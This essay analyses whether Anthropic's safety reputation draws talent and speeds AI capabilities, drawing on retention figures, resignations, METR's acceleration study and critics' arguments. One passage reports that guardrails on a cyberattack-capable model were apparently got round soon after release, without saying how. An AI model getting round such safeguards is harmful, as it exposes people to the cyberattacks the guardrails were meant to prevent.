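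Even that makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should. In a company that more than doubles every year, most employees joined within the past year and have had little time to become unhappy. New employees also have a reason to wait before leaving, because they don't get to keep any of their equity until it starts to vest after six months.

Different counts also give very different results. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) put Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in one group, whose engineering teams were growing two to three times faster than they were losing people. It excluded new AI labs from its long-term retention figures because they had not existed long enough.

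Counts of people moving between two companies can also mislead if the companies differ in size. Suppose 80 people leave a firm of 4,000 for a firm of 1,000, and 10 go the other way. The ratio of people is 8 to 1, but 2% of the large firm's staff moved and 1% of the small firm's, so the ratio of rates is only 2 to 1. SignalFire does not make clear which kind of ratio it calculated. If its 8 to 1 for OpenAI is a count of people, the ratio of rates would be about 3 to 1, using Pasricha's headcounts of 770 for OpenAI and 300 for Anthropic at the end of 2023.

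Zeki also found that 25% of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta, which has no particular reputation for safety, attracted nearly as many as Anthropic. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Fortune that the departures were due to large cash offers, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Zeki's researchers suspect that tighter limits on publishing research also put people off, and neither they nor the employees listed safety as a reason.

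John Jumper's move to Anthropic shows how little a prominent hire can prove about whether people join because of safety. Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. Two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Safety may have mattered to them, but DeepMind had also reassigned most of the AlphaFold authors to other projects in the previous year. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left within a day of Jumper and went to OpenAI.

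### Mission or money?

Anthropic's best evidence that its staff care about more than pay comes from the summer of 2025, when Meta was offering some researchers packages of $100 million. Amodei said that far fewer people had left Anthropic for Meta than had left other companies, and that some employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". He credited their belief in the mission. Anthropic refused to raise individual salaries in response to the offers, as Burleigh (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million*.

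Turning down that much money is stronger evidence than anything a person says in a job announcement. But Altman also boasted that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted such offers, although at least seven of its staff did go. So employees may refuse them because they believe in their company's prospects, whatever its attitude to safety.

Refusing also turned out to be profitable. Burleigh put Anthropic's value at $61.5 billion at the time. After its initial public offering in November 2026, it was worth roughly $1 trillion, about 16 times as much. An employee who held $7 million of shares in the summer of 2025 would now have more than $100 million, before allowing for the new shares Anthropic has issued since. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2025, but anyone who expected Anthropic to succeed had a financial reason to stay.

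By 2026 Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*. This deserves some weight, because a chief executive who promotes his company on its mission has good reason to believe the opposite. One applicant said an interviewer had asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Two former employees said the question was not part of the process in their time.

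The question is a poor test of motive because candidates can guess the right answer, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. One candidate who admitted disliking the idea of worthless shares wrote online that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Anthropic may therefore be selecting partly for people who know what to say. The pledge that the recruiter put to Vendrov would reveal more because it costs money.

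The jobs have changed too. In August 2026 Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000. It had about 90 vacancies in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Salespeople may care about AI risk, but it would be surprising if most of those at Anthropic had chosen it for that reason.

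Anthropic asks job candidates to accept a share price of zero, but it describes its commitment to safety much more mildly to investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its IPO, describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to safety and its purpose as developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The listed risks include human extinction and damage to Amodei's reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so as to sound like a normal business.

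Employees' motives also matter to how Anthropic is run. According to the S-1, the company created a special class of stock that lets employees vote on certain limited matters. As Mowshowitz reads it, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to protect the mission. Employees who cared mainly about the share price would be a weak safeguard for that mission.

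### Leaving because of safety

If people join Anthropic for safety, we would expect some to leave when they think the company is failing at it. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with an open letter. He warned that the world was in peril from AI and other crises, and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not accuse Anthropic of a specific safety failure, and he talked of studying poetry rather than joining a competitor.

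Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was a more direct challenge. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. Anthropic's staff understood the risks, he said, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

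Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. That makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared the pressure to race would eventually make it do so.

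Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he said and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried.

The same concern about safety can lead one researcher to resign and another to stay. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the best hope for a safe outcome will stay despite considerable alarm, while someone who thinks it is making the race worse will leave. Retention might well improve if Anthropic replaced its most worried staff with people who never thought about safety, so a high retention rate can't show how much employees care about it.

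### What better data would look like

The most useful records would cover people who held offers from Anthropic and another frontier developer at the same time. If the records included both pay packages and each person's choice, a researcher could estimate how much money candidates gave up to work at Anthropic, and whether safety researchers gave up more than salespeople. A result of zero would be ambiguous, because Anthropic says it turns away excellent candidates who don't share its mission, and it might have to pay more to hire from the smaller group that remains.

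Sudden changes in Anthropic's reputation could also help separate its effect from those of pay and products, which don't change overnight. In early 2026 the company refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts. A senior OpenAI researcher then announced a move to Anthropic, according to the blog essay *Mission as Management*. One person's move doesn't establish a trend, but Anthropic could compare job applications and offer acceptances before and after the dispute. The comparison would be hard to interpret, though, because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause at about the same time, which should have had the opposite effect on people who care about safety.

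Retention figures would be more informative if they separated employees by job, year of hiring and the date their shares vested. The IPO offers another test, because employees who stayed mainly for the money will have less reason to remain once they can sell their shares. Some who care about safety may also leave, since they will be able to afford to work on it independently. But if most of those who become rich stay, pay will no longer explain much, though it will still be unclear whether they stay for safety or because they enjoy building the most capable models.

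## Does Anthropic's safety reputation speed up AI capabilities?

Some critics think Anthropic's talent draw does harm. They argue that people who worry about AI join the company because they trust it, and then help to build dangerous systems sooner. Their charge has four links:

1. Anthropic's reputation for safety brings in people.
2. Many of those people do capabilities research.
3. Anthropic's models improve faster as a result.
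4. Rivals speed up in response.

The charge is true only if the first three links hold. If the fourth also holds, the harm would be much larger. Anthropic conceded in *Core Views* that its work might speed up dangerous technology, so the dispute is mostly about how much it does and whether the benefits are worth it.

### Recruits and the work they do

The accounts of people such as Leike and Vendrov make the first link credible for Anthropic's early researchers, but there is little evidence about the thousands hired since. When Leike moved to Anthropic, Fortune (2024) suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety might become increasingly important in the competition for AI talent. It also noted that he would be doing basically the same job. Moving a safety researcher from one frontier developer to another adds nothing to capabilities research.

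Shaya Zarkesh is a better example of what the critics have in mind, because the mission attracted him and he then did capabilities work. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) recalls joining Anthropic in October 2024, largely because he believed that the founders understood the risks of AI and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He first worked on research that used reinforcement learning to train models to operate computers, and later led a research infrastructure team.

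Nobody outside Anthropic knows how common this is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study by a group that evaluates AI models, might have given a partial answer. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Zarkesh says the company has recently moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. He credits it for that, but it also means that a substantial number had been working on capabilities.

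### What would the recruits have done otherwise?

Even if most of Anthropic's recruits work on capabilities, its hiring increases the number of people doing capabilities research only if some of those recruits would otherwise have done other work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic hires 100 people, 60 for capabilities research and 40 for safety research. Without Anthropic, 50 would have done capabilities research at rivals, 15 would have done safety research, and 35 would have done neither. Anthropic's hiring would then add 10 people to capabilities research and 25 to safety research.

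Now suppose only 30 would have done capabilities research at rivals, because the other 20 would have left the field. The net effect on capabilities rises from 10 people to 30.

| Work | At Anthropic | Without Anthropic, if 50 would join rivals | Without Anthropic, if 30 would join rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Safety research | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| Neither | 0 | 35 | 55 |

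The hiring does more good than harm only if the extra safety researchers offset the harm from the extra capabilities researchers. With 10 extra people on capabilities, each extra safety researcher would have to offset at least 0.4 of a capabilities researcher, and with 30, at least 1.2.

Critics should worry most about recruits who would refuse to work for OpenAI or Google but make an exception for Anthropic. An engineer who leaves OpenAI to do the same work at Anthropic hardly changes the total amount of capabilities work. Anthropic has hired many people from OpenAI and DeepMind, so a good part of its capabilities staff may be in this second group. But the more that people's decision to join depends on safety, the less likely they are to have done capabilities work elsewhere. Evidence that Anthropic's reputation attracts people who care about safety therefore strengthens the critics' argument.

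The 25 extra safety researchers may also do less for safety than it seems, because they all work in one place. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith worried that concentrating safety researchers at one company could produce groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise it, and leave the field too exposed to its failures. He still joined in 2025 to help design Claude's character, because he thought he could do this work better there. Anthropic's hiring pool already overlaps with its examiners. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

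The calculation leaves out rivals' reactions. A rival that loses 50 capabilities researchers will try to replace them. If it hires 40 people who would otherwise have worked outside AI, the number of extra capabilities researchers rises from 10 to 50. Rivals might also hire more people for safety, as the race-to-the-top argument predicts, which would raise the number of extra safety researchers.

### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

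The best evidence on the third link comes from METR, which concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and it is unsure how well the scores reflect ability in messier real-world work.

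However, METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is also confident that faster growth in the computation used for training does not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If METR's guess is right, hiring can account for only part of the remaining 20% or so. METR's finding is good evidence that Anthropic has become faster, but it does not show that Anthropic's recruits are the reason.

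It does not show that recruits are unimportant either. METR measured a change in speed, but steady, rapid hiring might produce much of a company's progress without ever accelerating it. If Anthropic's reputation attracted the people who built the AI systems that now help with the research, some of the 80% is also an indirect result of hiring.

Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The redaction is a reasonable precaution for a company worried about a race, but it also protects a commercial advantage.

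Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that extra power produces some of the progress. In his model, software progress is proportional to research labour (human and AI) to the power of 0.55, multiplied by research computing power to the power of 0.45. After allowing for the extra computing power, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

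With this formula, a company would need about 3.5 times as much research labour to double its rate of progress through labour alone, or twice as much if it also doubled its computing power for research. If Anthropic's reputation gave it 10% more research labour than it would otherwise have, its progress would be roughly 5% faster. This estimate would be too low if the reputation attracted a few exceptional researchers whose ideas made everyone else more productive.

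### Would rivals be slower without Anthropic?

Some critics think the harm began when Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI, and regard them as moderate accelerationists from then on. Dario Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wanted language models good enough to discuss human values with people, so that researchers could train them on human feedback. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he urged OpenAI to scale up its models as fast as possible but not to release them immediately. The plan was to get far enough ahead of less careful developers to have time for safety work.

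Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a few dozen chips counted as a large project. Some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. In January 2020, he and three other future founders of Anthropic also published research on scaling laws that any competitor could read. Scaling laws describe how a model improves with more data, more computation and greater size.

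According to Hao, GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into large language models and led researchers at Google and Meta to press their managers to do the same. Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic's researchers helped accelerate capabilities in the past, and gives Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example.

But most of the money came later. Google's leaders and Chinese investors committed to very large models only after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then, Anthropic's founders had been gone from OpenAI for nearly two years, and Anthropic was holding back Claude. Critics reply that without GPT-3, ChatGPT might have come years later or not at all. That is plausible, but nobody can measure the delay. The GPT-3 episode also took place before Anthropic had a reputation. It shows that people with a safety motive can speed up a race, which makes the charge against the company more believable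 but doesn't prove it.

The main evidence for the period since then is testimony. Zarkesh has talked to hundreds of people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media since he resigned. He believes Anthropic has accelerated the race by pushing the frontier, helping Chinese developers through distillation, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

*Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) also describes developers of free models, mostly in China, distilling leading American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Every advance that Anthropic releases therefore gives these developers something to learn from, but they can distill OpenAI's models too. Anthropic's contribution to their progress depends on how much better Claude is than the next best model available to them.

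Anthropic plausibly puts pressure on OpenAI and Google because both compete with it for the same customers and staff, but Zarkesh gives no figures for this. METR's work doesn't show whether rivals sped up because of Anthropic either. When METR included models from every developer in its analysis, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to the tests.

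The usual defence is that others would build the technology anyway. Some developers do not believe in the risks and would continue regardless of what Anthropic did. If Anthropic dropped out, they would have one fewer competitor and could more easily recruit people who want to work at the frontier.

The defence that rivals would have built the technology anyway is persuasive about whether it arrives but weaker about when. If rivals would have reached the same capabilities six months later without Anthropic, then Anthropic gave the world six months less to prepare. Hao's reporting is also a reason for caution, since she concluded that no company but OpenAI would have paid for such large models before ChatGPT. The defence is stronger today because several companies and countries have committed to building advanced AI.

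### When staying ahead looks altruistic

Zarkesh mainly argues that when people believe their company is the most responsible one, they find it easier to justify compromises on safety that keep it from falling behind. If they think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead seems altruistic. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much justification any decision that risked the company's position seemed to need.

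He adds that the belief gives people at Anthropic a reason to think badly of their rivals, especially Sam Altman, because the more they trust other developers, the harder it is to defend their own acceleration on safety grounds. He thinks this hostility, together with hawkish views on China, has held back national and international cooperation. He says he did not see the full extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

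Thompson, a business analyst who writes about technology companies, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its commercial interests aggressively. His example is Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic said was too dangerous for the public because it could carry out cyberattacks. Two months later the company released Fable, a version with guardrails, and somebody apparently found a way around them soon afterwards. Thompson thinks the model may well have justified the caution and that the release made business sense, but he finds the way Anthropic justifies such decisions unusual.

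Anthropic's stated aims have also changed. In 2023, it said in *Core Views* that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up capabilities progress. In its 2026 S-1, it set out plans for recursive self-improvement. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on its overall pace and the models it expected to build.

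The 2023 statement was about publishing and was not a promise to stop training better models. Carlsmith notes some evidence that early investors thought Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier. He distinguishes between breaking a promise and benefiting from a genuine reluctance that did not last. He thinks sacrifices such as holding back Claude show that the reluctance was real. That may mean the company was not dishonest. But using AI to speed up AI research increases the rate of progress, so Anthropic has given up the aim of avoiding any such increase, an aim that once reassured people who worried about joining it.

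The change fits Zarkesh's account, but it also fits a simpler one. Anthropic's leaders may have become convinced that rivals would soon automate AI research and decided, without any self-deception, to do it first. Their recent conduct also counts against the idea that they will never risk their lead. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for embedding outside evaluators and delaying its next model. He also credits it with setting precedents for transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation and raising public awareness of AI's risks, but he still finds its overall effect on the world hard to justify.

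Zarkesh predicted that Anthropic would find it hard to support any limit on the pace of AI that hurt its competitive position, because there would always be reasonable objections to such a limit. Days later, Jared Kaplan objected to OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity. But Zarkesh had also called such a measure only a very rough guide to the harm a model can do, and had suggested that OpenAI might favour it for competitive reasons. An objection can be both sound and self-serving, so this exchange can't settle what motivates Anthropic.

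### Does Anthropic act on what it believes?

Nate Soares, who writes as So8res, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he does not know whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary, and that Anthropic's leaders are not doing this.

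Soares cites a September interview in which the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon's resignation and said that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon almost immediately rejected that description. If Amodei wants governments to act on an extreme danger, answering vaguely about it makes that less likely. But he also publicly called for slower development in the same month and has since proposed legislation, both attempts to change the circumstances.

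On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Steven Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". These opinions are evidence that the company's reputation has suffered among the people it once attracted most easily. But the critics are mostly reasoning from the same public facts, so their opinions are not independent evidence that Anthropic has accelerated AI.

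An Anthropic spokesperson replied in the same article that the company had sought "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision. This reply restates the race-to-the-top argument but doesn't address the charge that Anthropic speeds up AI development. To answer that charge, Anthropic would have to show that it has improved its rivals' behaviour more than it has sped them up.

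Even some severe critics accept part of that answer. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success helps it influence policy. But CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead on safety research, and expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, racing for the lead could shorten the time available for safety research by more than the lead adds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be inadequate. He thinks Anthropic's approach suits a world in which safety problems are difficult but solvable by careful engineering, and looks grim if they are much harder than that.

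Carlsmith offers the most detailed defence of Anthropic, even though he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future above 10%. Like Anthropic, he thought a frontier company could study dangers and influence rivals and regulators in ways that outsiders can't. He judged that these benefits probably outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the race, and he felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it.

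He also saw weaknesses in his own case. Imagining the industry without Anthropic means working out what all its staff would be doing instead, the same difficulty as in the example of the 100 recruits. And he was wary of any argument that relied on the company doing good things that would severely damage its business.

Carlsmith did not think his decision to join Anthropic depended on the company being good overall. A person can do useful safety work inside a harmful institution, as long as the work does more good than the harm they cause by strengthening the institution. This argument is much stronger for a safety researcher than for someone whose job is to make Claude more capable. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or published safety research, and he wished he were more confident that it would.
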